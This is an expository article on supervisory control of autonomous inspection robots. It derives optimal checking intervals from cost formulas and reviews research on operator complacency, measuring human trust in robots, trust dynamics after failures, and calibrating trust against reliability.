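Moray (1980) explains Sheridan's answer in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*. Suppose each look at a gauge carries a fixed penalty C. If the supervisor waits a time T between looks, the penalty averages C/T per hour, so it shrinks with longer waits. But the last reading loses value as the gauge drifts, and eventually it is no better a guide than the gauge's long-run average. The supervisor should look again when the value of the last reading minus C/T is greatest. For many common processes, this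 difference has a clear peak some time after each look.

### A checking interval for the inspection robot

The example robot is simpler than a drifting gauge because it is either working or stuck. The operator checks it every T hours. Let c be the cost of one check, r the failure rate, and k the loss per hour while the robot is stuck and unnoticed.

The checks cost c/T per hour. The chance of a fault in any one interval is about rT. The fault is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average the robot is stuck for T/2 before the operator finds it, at a loss of kT/2. The expected loss per interval is therefore rT × kT/2, and dividing by T gives rkT/2 per hour. Adding the two costs gives:

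Hourly cost ≈ c/T + rkT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rk/2, is zero:

T = √(2c/(rk))

At that interval the two terms are equal, so the operator loses as much to checking as to faults found late.

For the example robot, c is 1 minute, k is 10 minutes per hour and r is 1/20 per hour. The best interval is √(2/0.5) = 2 hours.

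| Interval | Checking (minutes per hour) | Faults found late (minutes per hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.0 | 0.04 | 6.04 |
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 8 hours | 0.125 | 2.0 | 2.125 |

Over an eight-hour shift, an operator who checks this robot every ten minutes loses about 48 minutes, while one who checks it only at the end of the day loses about 17. An operator who checked at the best interval would lose 8. The end-of-day operator is much closer to the optimum, but only because a stuck robot wastes so little time here, ten minutes for each hour it goes unnoticed. If it wasted 30 minutes per unnoticed hour, the two operators would do equally badly.

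### What a wrong belief costs

An operator who believes the robot has one fault every 80 hours, a quarter of the true rate, will calculate a checking interval of 4 hours. One who believes it has a fault every 5 hours, four times the true rate, will check every hour. Either mistake raises the time lost from 1.0 to 1.25 minutes per hour. Most of that is time with a stuck robot for the over-trusting operator and time spent checking for the under-trusting one.

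In general, if the believed failure rate is wrong by a factor of m in either direction, the cost rises by a factor of (√m + 1/√m)/2. An error of a factor of two adds only 6%, while an error of a factor of 100 makes the cost about five times as high. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely. Four recorded faults are enough to estimate it to within a factor of four with 95% confidence, and the example robot would have that many in about 80 hours, or ten shifts.

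Checking too early and checking too late lose the same amount of time only when the interval is wrong by the same ratio, such as half or twice the best interval. Checking an hour too late, after 3 hours, loses 1.08 minutes per hour, while checking an hour too early loses 1.25. An operator who is unsure of the best interval by an hour or so should therefore wait longer, if the losses really are this mild.

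### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it doesn't suit a robot with a part that is wearing out. It also assumes the interval between checks is short compared with the mean time between failures. The approximation is accurate enough here, since an exact calculation gives 2 hours and 4 minutes.

This calculation assumes that every check reveals any fault. If a glance at the camera picture reveals a jammed track only half the time, independently of earlier glances, the robot stays stuck for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The best interval between checks then falls to about 70 minutes.

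The cost of a check may not be fixed either. Moray points out that it can be money, or the chance of missing something important elsewhere while looking. While an operator with eight robots checks one, another may be waiting. If this quadruples the cost of a check, the best interval doubles to 4 hours. A busy operator with an accurate view of the robot would then check as often as an idle one who over-trusts it by a factor of four.

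Moray adds that working out the interval between checks and keeping track of when it ends add to the supervisor's load. A timer would take over most of that work.

The formula also leaves out requests for help, each of which shows that the robot hasn't jammed. Suppose the requests get through and come at random, every 40 minutes on average. Two hours without one then mean a roughly 40% chance of a serious fault, whereas an operator who ignores the requests would put the chance at about 10%. The best time to check is after about 80 minutes without a request, which reduces the loss to about 0.7 minutes per hour.

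Finally, the loss must grow steadily with the time the robot is stuck. The best interval depends heavily on the size of that loss. The 12-minute limit that gives a 99% chance of finding the robot working would be the best interval only if each hour the robot is stuck unnoticed were as bad as losing about 1,000 minutes of the operator's time.

### When harm is faster than any check

Suppose a fault does lasting harm after 3 minutes, for example because the robot keeps pushing against a fragile pipe. A check prevents the harm only if it comes within those 3 minutes. An operator who checks every 2 hours therefore catches 3/120, or 2.5%, of faults in time. Checking every hour doubles the work and catches 5%.

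No compromise interval is best in this case. If the harm costs H minutes of the operator's time, the hourly cost for any interval of at least 3 minutes (1/20 of an hour) is:

c/T + rH(1 − 1/(20T)) = rH + (c − rH/20)/T

If c is greater than rH/20, the total loss keeps falling as T grows, so it is best never to check for this kind of fault. If c is smaller, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks, down to a check every 3 minutes. For the example robot, the threshold is H = 400 minutes. Any greater harm justifies spending 20 minutes of every hour on checks.

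A site with such a robot can have someone watch it continuously, but this gives up most of the benefit of autonomy and requires that person to stay alert for a fault that occurs once in 20 hours.

The robot could also stop safely by itself, as Perseverance does when too many of its position checks fail. A robot that has stopped without doing damage can wait for the operator, so the two-hour interval makes sense again. This protection depends on how well the robot detects its own faults. If it stops in time for 95% of them, a harmful fault still occurs once in 400 hours, which is a 2% chance in an eight-hour shift, compared with 33% without the protection.

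If neither is possible, the site can limit the total time the robot spends alone. Checks at long intervals do almost nothing to prevent the harm, so its probability depends on the total hours the robot is alone. To keep that probability below 1%, the site can leave the example robot alone for only 12 minutes over the whole job, however often somebody checks on it. With the 95% protection, the limit is 4 hours.

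### How people choose when each look has a cost

In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) compared people's choices with the optimal strategy. Participants predicted a signal that varied randomly but smoothly, and they decided when to take the next sample. Their performance score was the average penalty for sampling plus the mean squared difference between the signal and the participant's setting.

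The participants departed from the optimum in several consistent ways. For example, they tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when the optimal strategy called for them. From some of the results, Sheridan and Rouse also worked out the signal characteristics for which each participant's behaviour would have been closest to optimal. They used the difference between these and the true characteristics to measure how far off each participant was.

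The same method works for the inspection robot. Solving the interval formula for the failure rate gives r = 2c/(kT²). The operator who checks every ten minutes behaves as if the robot had a serious fault every 8 minutes, while the one who checks every eight hours behaves as if it had one every 320 hours. Believing those rates would justify how often each operator checks, but the operators may not actually believe them.

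Moray attributes the shortfall in Sheridan and Rouse's experiments to people using less information than they should when they predicted. Someone who gets less out of each reading will make predictions that go wrong sooner, so the reluctance to wait may have been reasonable rather than simply over-cautious.

*Costly information sampling* (2019) later found a similar tendency. Participants in a pointing task weighed the price of information against a possible reward. They adjusted correctly when the costs changed, but almost all of them gathered more information than was optimal.

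These results suggest that people check too often when they know they lose something with each check. But participants in both tasks got something useful from every sample, whereas an operator who checks a working robot learns only that it is still working. It seems risky to assume that the same people would check too often for a fault that occurs once in several weeks.

With enough practice, people can match how often they check an instrument to how fast it changes. Moray describes a 1966 experiment in which Senders and colleagues had people monitor four meters that fluctuated at different speeds. The ideal rate comes from the sampling theorem in information theory, which requires 2W samples per second for a signal that contains frequencies up to W cycles per second. Beginners' looking patterns varied widely, and some might simply go round the meters clockwise. After several hours of practice,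 people looked at each meter about as often as the theorem requires, without being aware of their eye movements.

Moray doubts that this would work for rare events. An operator who overestimates how often they happen would at least keep checking, although this takes attention from other things. He thinks the greater danger is that operators treat a low probability as zero and gradually stop looking. Learning theory predicts this, because a habit that is never rewarded dies out. He suggests that where operators call up displays on a computer, it could record which ones they open and remind them of any they haven't opened for a long time.

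When operators check at the best interval, this problem gets worse as robots improve, because a smaller share of checks find a fault. The chance that a check finds one is about rT, which at the best interval equals √(2cr/k). For the example robot, that is one check in ten. For a robot with one serious fault in 1,000 hours and the same costs, the best interval is about 14 hours, and its operator would be right to check that often even though only one check in 70 finds anything.

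### When is an operator complacent?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a fault doesn't prove an operator was complacent, though accident investigators often treat it that way. They took complacency to mean checking too seldom, and argued that even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults. We therefore have to know the best rate before we can call anyone complacent.

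An operator who checks the example robot every 2 hours is following the best schedule for the faults described at the start, but would be too late for 97.5% of faults that do their harm in 3 minutes. If the operator missed such a fault while following the schedule that the known costs justified, the mistake would lie with whoever sent out a robot that can do such harm and doesn't stop itself. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki making a similar point, that poor system design may be to blame.

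The same article shows how freely investigators can use the word "complacency". In a review of accidents and incidents involving British railway track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. The human-factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones suggests asking instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Better information about the robot would help only an operator who failed to see the risk, which in the checking formula means underestimating r or k. An operator who accepted the risk may have estimated both correctly and judged that a check wasn't worth making.

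### Why one model gave the same optimum at any reliability

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto tried to meet Moray and Inagaki's standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with three equally important tasks. Participants steered with a joystick, managed fuel levels and monitored four engine gauges. Automation normally corrected any abnormal gauge reading. When it failed to, participants had ten seconds to step in, and nobody told them if they missed the failure.

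Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The more reliable automation corrected 87.5% of them, leaving two for the participant, and the less reliable automation corrected 56.25%, leaving seven. The researchers estimated how much a person would miss on each task if they looked at it at various fixed rates. They then searched for the combination of rates with the lowest total penalty, assuming one look per second.

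The best strategy was practically the same for both kinds of automation. It was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. This seems to contradict the checking formula, which doubles the interval for a robot that fails a quarter as often.

The difference arises because the model penalizes the percentage of failures that a person misses. Missing both failures in a reliable block is therefore as bad as missing all seven in an unreliable one, so each failure of the reliable automation counts three and a half times as much. Failures come at random and last ten seconds, so the percentage that a person catches depends on how often they look and hardly at all on the number of failures.

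The checking formula gives the same result if we score faults this way. Suppose a second inspection robot fails a quarter as often as the first, but each hour it is stuck costs four times as much. The product rk is unchanged, so the best interval is still 2 hours. The two calculations use the same mathematics but different assumptions about whether a rarer fault is worse.

Scoring by percentages is reasonable in an experiment that tells participants to treat the three tasks as equally important, but it is harder to defend for most real robots, because a jammed track blocks a corridor just as badly however rare jams are. If every missed failure did the same amount of harm, people with the more reliable automation should check less often. For failures three and a half times rarer, the square-root formula would make the interval between checks about 1.9 times as long, though the formula fits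 this task only loosely because of the ten-second limit.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to eye-tracking records from 24 people they had tested in an earlier experiment on missed failures. Participants with consistently reliable automation looked at the gauges less than the others did, and less than the model's optimum. If each failure did the same amount of harm, at least some of that difference would have been justified.

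Their looking became less efficient during the first three of the twelve blocks, then improved, and by the eighth it was comparable to that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to develop with long experience of reliable automation. By the model's standard, the participants did look too rarely at first, so the result counts more against complacency as an explanation of their behaviour than as a description of it. Even after their looking had become comparable, they detected a smaller share of failures than the other groups, and an investigator who knew only about the missed failures would not have seen that their looking had improved.

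## How trust is measured and how it changes

The way an operator checks a robot shows what failure rate they are acting on, but not whether they believe that rate. Researchers usually find out what people believe about a robot by asking them. Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that most studies used a questionnaire after the task. Others asked for ratings while the robot worked, or recorded what people did, such as how often they took over from the robot.

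### Asking people and watching them

Questionnaires are easy to use, but Khavas points out that people may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. When nothing is at stake, they also report more trust than they would act on if they were at risk. Some researchers write their own questions for a single study, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other studies.

A trust score taken at the end of a session also misses what happened earlier. Suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10 for 50 minutes, then drops to 4 for the last ten because a track jams. The final questionnaire records a 4, although the average over the hour was 7.3. Desai, in a 2012 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, addressed this by measuring the area under the trust curve over the whole session.

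Drawing such a curve requires ratings during the task. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) let 65 people move a trust slider whenever they liked while they directed a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station. The arm sorted coloured cubes using one of two programs, and the screen showed the program's name. One program placed every cube correctly and the other misplaced half of them.

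The timing of slider movements depended mainly on how far the arm had got with the current cube, and little on whether it had succeeded or how much people trusted it. People seem to reconsider their trust when a job ends, and the operator of a robot that inspects a building for two hours between checks has few occasions to do so.

Behavioural measures avoid biased answers. Khavas lists four kinds: how often people intervene, which robot or person they choose for the next task, whether they follow a robot's advice, and other changes in how they behave around it. For a robot that works alone, a researcher could also record how long the operator leaves it between checks. But these measures all record reliance, so the researcher still has to decide whether that reliance reflects trust or something else, such as workload.

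### When the measures disagree

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), Chiou, McCabe and colleagues had 20 operators take a robot to a victim and back five times in a simulated disaster. The operators could steer with a joypad or let the robot drive itself, and for half of them the robot could also switch between these modes. The operators rated their trust after each run. In both groups, the robot drove itself nearly 80% of the time on average. The researchers found no correlation between an operator's trust score and the time the robot spent driving itself.

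This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With ten people in each group, only a correlation stronger than about 0.65 would have been statistically significant. Nearly everyone also gave high trust ratings, averaging 4.4 out of 5 in one group and 4.7 in the other, so there was little variation in trust that could have predicted anything.

In another experiment, people relied more on a robot than on an AI, even though they gave the robot a lower trust rating. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 100 people online to identify emotions in photographs of faces. Each person had a partner, presented as an AI, a robot or a human, and could let the partner answer any question. The robot got the lowest average trust rating during the task, 3.30 out of 7, compared with 3.72 for the AI, but people let the robot answer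 28% of the questions and the AI only 19%.

Maehigashi and Yamada didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. They compared the ratings people gave during the task with a longer trust questionnaire they filled in afterwards. The two correlated moderately for the robot (0.40) but not for the AI or the human, so even two sets of answers from the same people may not agree.

A study of supervisors with other work to do suggests one reason why people's reliance on a robot can differ from their trust in it. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that picked items from grocery shelves. The students also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball at the same time. They could let the robot try to pick an item, or interrupt it and pick the item themselves with a joystick.

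The researchers then fitted a formula for the chance that a student would rely on the robot. When an obstacle blocked the robot's direct path to the item, which made the task hard, the formula was:

Chance of relying = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)))

T is trust, which the students rated on an 11-point scale, and G is their engagement in the ball task, roughly their percentage score divided by ten. A student with a trust of 7 and an engagement of 5 relies on the robot 67% of the time. One with a trust of 3 and an engagement of 9 relies on it 82% of the time, because they are too busy to interrupt it. On easy tasks, both rely on it about 99% of the time.

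Using trust scores to predict which of these two students would leave the robot alone would give the wrong answer. The formula comes from only 11 people, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. In an earlier study with the same kind of picking task but no moving ball, the interruption rate was 17%, compared with 9.5% here. People's confidence in their own skill also matters. Mangalindan and Srivastava cite a 1994 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, which found that people are more likely to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

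### What trust scores depend on

Many experiments have looked for what raises or lowers trust in robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010 and averaged their usable results. Ten of the studies together had 69 usable correlations between trust and another factor, and 11 together had 47 usable differences in trust between experimental groups. The table gives the average effects, with the number of studies in brackets. The last column shows how far the groups' average trust differed, in standard deviations.

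| Factor | Correlation with trust | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot, overall | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes, such as its appearance | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment, such as the task and team | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Human, such as experience and personality | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

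The robot's performance had the strongest link with trust on both measures, but a correlation of 0.34 means performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust scores. The results behind that average also varied far more than chance would explain, so the link may be much stronger in some settings than in others. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, though they found nearly the same effect (0.71 and 0.74).

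The evidence on the other factors is less clear. Hancock and colleagues' text treats the correlation for environmental factors as indistinguishable from zero, but their table gives it a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.20. The small effects for human factors partly reflect how few studies there were, and Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that people's characteristics don't matter. Ten years later, Hancock's group updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, which kept the same three groups of factors and found significant influences on trust in all three.

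Almost all the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust by asking people once, after they had interacted with the robot. The averages therefore describe what affects questionnaire scores. A site manager can't use them to estimate how much longer operators would leave a robot alone if it failed half as often.

### After a robot fails

Desai and colleagues changed a robot's reliability while people operated it. In their 2012 experiment, operators could switch between letting the robot drive itself and driving it with the robot's assistance. Chiou and colleagues report that operators switched modes when reliability fell, and took longer to switch back after it recovered than they had taken to switch away. The effect of lower reliability on trust also faded over time. In a 2013 experiment, Desai's team asked people at regular intervals during the task how their trust had changed.

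If the example robot jams twice in a morning because of a loose cable, its operator might start checking it every half hour. After an engineer replaces the cable, the best interval is 2 hours again, but an operator whose trust recovers as slowly as that of Desai's participants will keep checking too often for a while.

In 1992, Lee and Moray studied trust after faults, using a simulated pasteurization plant that people ran partly by hand and partly through automation. After each trial, participants answered several questions, including how much they trusted the system overall. The researchers described the answers with an autoregressive model, in which each score depends partly on earlier ones. In such a model, a fault continues to lower trust after it has been repaired, because the lower score carries over into the next one. The loss then shrinks over the following trials, at a rate that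 depends on how much trust carries over from one trial to the next.

### A model of trust after each task

Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated such a model from their grocery-picking experiment. Each of the 11 students supervised the robot through 60 tasks in random order, 30 easy and 30 hard, and rated their trust after every one. When it worked alone, the robot succeeded at 96% of the easy tasks and 75% of the hard ones. On some tasks it asked for help instead of trying. The model is:

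New trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the latest task + random variation

The effect depends on what the robot did, whether it succeeded, how hard the task was and whether the student interrupted. Suppose a student's trust is 7 and the robot then fails at a hard task. The student keeps 92% of that trust, or 6.44. A hard failure has an effect of −0.43, so the new trust is 6.01. The table shows the result of each kind of event for the same student, leaving out random variation.

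| Latest task | Effect | New trust, starting from 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, hard | +0.78 | 7.22 |
| Success, easy | +0.76 | 7.20 |
| Request for help, hard | +0.52 | 6.96 |
| Request for help, easy | +0.26 | 6.70 |
| Student interrupts the robot | −0.12 | 6.32 |
| Failure, easy | −0.38 | 6.06 |
| Failure, hard | −0.43 | 6.01 |

A positive effect doesn't always raise trust, because 8% of the old score is lost each time. At a trust score of 7, the effect has to exceed 0.56 to raise it, so a request for help slightly lowers this student's trust.

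One failure lowers this student's trust by about a point, while one success raises it by a fifth of a point. After the hard failure, trust returns to 7 only after four easy successes in a row. Even then, it is lower than it would have been without the failure, because it would have kept rising during those tasks. In the model, that gap halves about every eight tasks, which took roughly eight minutes in this experiment.

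In the model, trust also falls when the student interrupts the robot, even though the student never sees whether it would have succeeded. Interrupting may make people trust the robot less, or they may interrupt when they see it getting into trouble. The estimates can't separate these explanations.

The figure for easy failures is also uncertain because the robot rarely failed at easy tasks, leaving only about a dozen such failures among all 11 students. The average rating was 6.36 after an easy failure and 6.68 after a hard one, so people might mind easy failures more than the model implies.

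The model conflicts with one of Desai's findings. In the model, a failure in the fiftieth task lowers trust exactly as much as one in the fifth if trust is the same beforehand, and a failure lowers trust more when trust is higher. In Desai's experiment, lower reliability affected trust less as time went on. That is closer to how someone should weigh evidence, since one more failure changes the observed failure rate much less after 100 tasks than after ten.

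The model effectively averages over roughly the last dozen tasks, far too few to distinguish a good robot from an excellent one. If it also holds for easy tasks with lower failure rates than the experiment tested, trust would settle at about 9.4 for a robot that fails once in 100 tasks and about 9.5 for one that fails once in 1,000. The random variation in trust from one task to the next is several times larger than that difference. If people's trust works this way, an operator's trust score will be very little help in judging rare faults, such as the inspection robot's jammed tracks.

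### Trust in a slow robot

Trust can also fall when nobody has seen the robot fail. In the experiment with photographs of faces, the partner announced before each question how long it would need to answer, from 1 to 20 seconds. These times were random, and no partner was actually answering. Participants never saw the partner's answers, so they could not judge its accuracy.

Participants still trusted the robot less, and chose it less often, when the wait was longer. For each standard deviation increase in waiting time, trust fell by 0.73 standard deviations and reliance by 0.72. Maehigashi and Yamada calculated these figures from group averages, which hide individual differences and make the link look stronger than it would be for one person. Their analysis suggested that waiting reduced reliance partly by reducing trust.

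They repeated the experiment with a small talking robot on the table in front of each participant and analysed the results of 17 students. The effects were weaker, at 0.26 standard deviations for trust and 0.39 for reliance. The length of the wait explained 7% of the variation in trust and 15% in reliance.

A robot that slows down to cross rubble safely could therefore lose some of its operator's trust. This probably depends on whether the operator is watching. Participants in these experiments had to sit through each wait they accepted, but an operator who leaves a robot alone for two hours has other things to do and may not know or care that it spent an extra minute on the rubble.

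### From an hour to several weeks

All these experiments were short. The grocery-picking sessions lasted an hour, and the sessions with the trust slider were designed to take 30 to 60 minutes. In the experiments on waiting, someone who accepted all 40 waits spent a total of seven minutes waiting. Khavas wrote in 2021 that researchers had neglected the long-term effects of failures, including how the loss of trust after a failure changes as people become more familiar with a robot.

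Familiarity can change trust within a single session. In the simulated disaster, trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 over five runs among operators whose robot could change modes itself, even though the tasks and the sensor interference were the same each time. Chiou and colleagues suggest that these operators were getting to know the system. Their performance also improved over the runs. The trust ratings were so close to the top of the scale that the questionnaire could hardly have recorded a further increase.

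Failures also happen close together in short experiments. Each student in the grocery-picking study saw about five failures in an hour. The operator of the inspection robot would need about 100 operating hours, or more than two weeks of daily shifts, to see as many serious faults.

It is unclear how to apply the model at that pace. If trust recovers with each new success, and the operator sees one success at each two-hourly check, half the effect of a jam will remain after about eight checks, or two working days. If trust recovers with time alone, half the effect might be gone within ten minutes. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because its tasks were only about a minute apart.

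A longer deployment could show whether trust recovers overnight after a failure or only once the robot has worked properly again. The gaps between missions in the 35-day trial at the Joint European Torus would have shown this if operators had rated their trust after every mission.

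## Comparing trust with reliability

To judge whether an operator trusts a robot too much or too little, we have to compare the operator's trust rating with what the robot can do. A rating of 8 out of 10 might be too high for a robot that jams every morning and too low for one that has run for a year without a fault.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fail to match a machine's capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how much trust attaches to a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) or follows changes in its capability from moment to moment (temporal specificity).

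Suppose a site has an old robot, the example robot and a new one, and we ask two operators how many hours each robot runs between serious faults.

| Robot | Actual hours between faults | Guesses with poor calibration | Guesses with poor resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| Example | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| New | 80 | 320 | 25 |

The operator with poor calibration always guesses four times too high but knows exactly how the robots compare. With the costs in the example, this operator would leave each robot alone for twice as long as its record warrants. The operator with poor resolution is right about the example robot and the typical robot on the site, but hardly distinguishes the best from the worst. This operator would check the old robot every 1 hour 47 minutes instead of every hour, and the new one every 2 hours 14 minutes instead of every 4 hours. Poor resolution therefore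 leads to checking some robots too rarely and others too often. An operator can have poor resolution and good calibration only if we judge calibration by the average.

An operator's trust can lack functional specificity even if they know how often each robot breaks down. For example, someone who trusts the patrol robot in *Harness Robotic OS* as a whole might take a completed patrol as proof that there was no damage, although the robot reaches waypoints more reliably than it detects damage. An operator's trust lacks temporal specificity if they are as confident in a robot with a worn bearing as they were when the bearing was new.

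### Subtracting one score from another

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, compare trust with capability by subtraction. Their system does this for a chatbot while a person is using it:

Gap = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust and M is an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. The designer sets a tolerance τ. The person counts as over-trusting the chatbot if H − M is above τ, under-trusting it if H − M is below −τ, and well calibrated otherwise.

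Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. H's starting value came from a questionnaire, and it then changed with their ratings and whether they accepted each answer. M started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general benchmark, and an observer adjusted it during the session. All 15 sessions began in under-trust, before anyone had used the chatbot. The participants rated their intention to trust it at 5.0 out of 7 on average, so they were not especially suspicious, but they would have needed to average more than 6 on the questionnaire to start inside the band.

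A questionnaire score and a probability of failure have no common unit. Rescaling turns a 6 out of 7 into 0.83, but the person who gave the 6 did not mean that the chatbot would be right 83% of the time. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not independently validated the comparison between the two scales. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a 2026 study of explainable AI, criticizes the common practice of measuring trust with one overall self-report, even though calibration is a relation between trust and performance.

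The width of the band largely determines how many people count as miscalibrated. Ding and colleagues chose tolerances of 0.06 to 0.08 in pilot tests, which put 72% of the 144 recorded steps outside the band. A tolerance of 0.02 would have put 94% outside, and one of 0.30 would have put 9% outside. They made the band narrowest for legal tasks so that the system would react most readily there, but it reacted least often on those tasks because the gaps were smaller.

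Whether people seem to trust robots too much or too little can depend on which figure we compare with their trust score. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of five people and five robots, without human participants. In the baseline scenario, the robots' reliability was 70% and trust averaged 58.6 out of 100 at the end. The paper reports the difference of about 11 points as the calibration error, so the simulated people seem to under-trust the robots. But only 50.8% of tasks succeeded, and compared with that figure, trust was about 8 points too high. Task success isn't a clean measure of the robots, because it also depends on the simulated people, but we can't tell from a trust score of 58.6 which percentage it should match.

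Timing can also create a gap between trust and reliability. In one legal session, the observer lowered M to 0.49 for a planted error before the participant had seen the answer. The log recorded over-trust of 0.38, and the participant's trust fell only at the next step. An operator who hasn't yet seen that their robot jammed five minutes ago is in the same position. Nobody can adjust their trust to a fault they haven't seen, so it is fairer to compare an operator's trust with how often the robot fails than with whether it is working at that moment.

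### Time as a common unit

We can measure trust in a robot that works alone by the interval the operator accepts between checks, and compare it with the interval that the failure rate and the stakes warrant. For the example robot, the warranted interval is 2 hours. The operator who checks every ten minutes accepts a twelfth of that, and the one who checks at the end of an eight-hour day accepts four times the warranted interval.

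The tolerance band can then be based on the time lost by choosing the wrong interval. If the interval is x times the best one, the hourly loss is (x + 1/x)/2 times the minimum. A site willing to lose a quarter more than the minimum can accept any interval from 1 to 4 hours, while one willing to lose a tenth more can accept roughly 1 hour 17 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. Someone still has to choose the acceptable extra loss, but it is an amount of time, which a manager and an operator can argue about far more easily than a tolerance of 0.07.

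Uncertainty about the robot's failure rate widens the band further. From four recorded faults, we can estimate that rate only to within a factor of four, and so the warranted interval between checks only to within a factor of two. We therefore couldn't confidently say that an operator who checks every 3 hours is relying on the robot too much.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends comparing users' beliefs about a robot's limits with its measured limits, and favouring evidence from behaviour over evidence from attitudes. The accepted interval is evidence from behaviour, but its weakness is that it measures reliance rather than trust. Each row of the following table describes a situation that would lead an operator to check the example robot only once in eight hours.

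| Explanation | Believed hours between faults | Cost of a check | Loss per hour stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 320 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Workload | 20 | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Indifference | 20 | 1 minute | 38 seconds |

Only the operator in the first row over-trusts the robot. The busy operator estimates the failure rate correctly and is making a sensible choice, though the site may need another operator. The indifferent operator also estimates the rate correctly but cares less about lost robot work than the site does, so showing them the robot's fault record would not change what they do.

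We can tell these operators apart by asking how long they expect the robot to run before a serious fault, much as Perkins and colleagues asked players of their computer game. The answers are still in hours, and workload and indifference no longer affect the comparison. However, this method measures only the belief behind the trust, and an operator who expects 20 hours may still feel uneasy after one. It also gives no warranted interval for faults that cause harm within minutes.

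### Cases that a single comparison gets wrong

Suppose the example robot spends half its time in dry tunnels, where it has a serious fault every 60 hours, and half in wet ones, where it has one every 12 hours. Overall, it has one every 20 hours. An operator who expects one every 20 hours everywhere overestimates the fault rate in dry tunnels and underestimates it in wet ones. These errors cancel out, so the average gap between expected and actual fault rates would show perfect calibration.

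This error matters little for scheduling checks. An operator who checks every 2 hours in all tunnels loses 1.0 minute per hour, compared with 0.93 minutes using the best interval for each kind of tunnel. The error matters much more when the operator decides where to send the robot. On a one-hour trip, the operator expects a 5% chance of a serious fault, but the true chance is 1.7% in a dry tunnel and 8% in a wet one. If a serious fault in a wet tunnel means losing the robot to the water, an operator who refuses any risk above 5% will send it on a trip they would have refused had they known the true risk.

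Suppose an operator watches a robot work for eight hours without a fault and concludes that it must average about 20 hours between faults, which happens to be true. A robot that averages only 5 hours between faults would also get through eight hours without one 20% of the time, and the operator would have believed the same of it. The operator's trust is still calibrated by Lee and See's definition. Benk and Sokol's *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from the research literature, which requires the system's trustworthiness to cause the trust. Researchers usually test this by changing how trustworthy a system is and measuring whether people's reliance changes too. An operator who had seen only one short run would probably fail such a test.

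An operator who arrived at the correct two-hour interval by luck can still use it for today's schedule, but may misjudge the interval for the next robot, or misjudge whether this one can be left alone for longer. A site that audits only whether its operators' intervals are correct won't notice the problem until that happens.

An operator can have good reason to trust a less reliable robot more for a short period if its faults are predictable. Suppose a robot's track always slips off after 50 to 60 minutes of driving. Its mean time between faults is under an hour, far shorter than the example robot's. But an operator who resets the track every 45 minutes can be almost certain of finding the robot working each time, while the example robot has only a 96% chance of lasting 45 minutes. The less reliable robot will, however, need about ten resets in a shift.

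In their review, Lee and See list performance as one basis of trust and count both predictability and reliability as aspects of it. A question like "How much do you trust this robot?" mixes the two. If we instead ask "Will it still be working in 45 minutes?", we can check the answer, and we can distinguish an operator who doubts it will from one who would leave the same robot alone for two hours.

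### Public opinion and driverless cars

Surveys about driverless cars raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is about one in 300,000, compared with one in 53,000 for human drivers in the same areas. If most people in a survey still said they wouldn't trust a driverless car to carry them, that wouldn't necessarily be under-trust.

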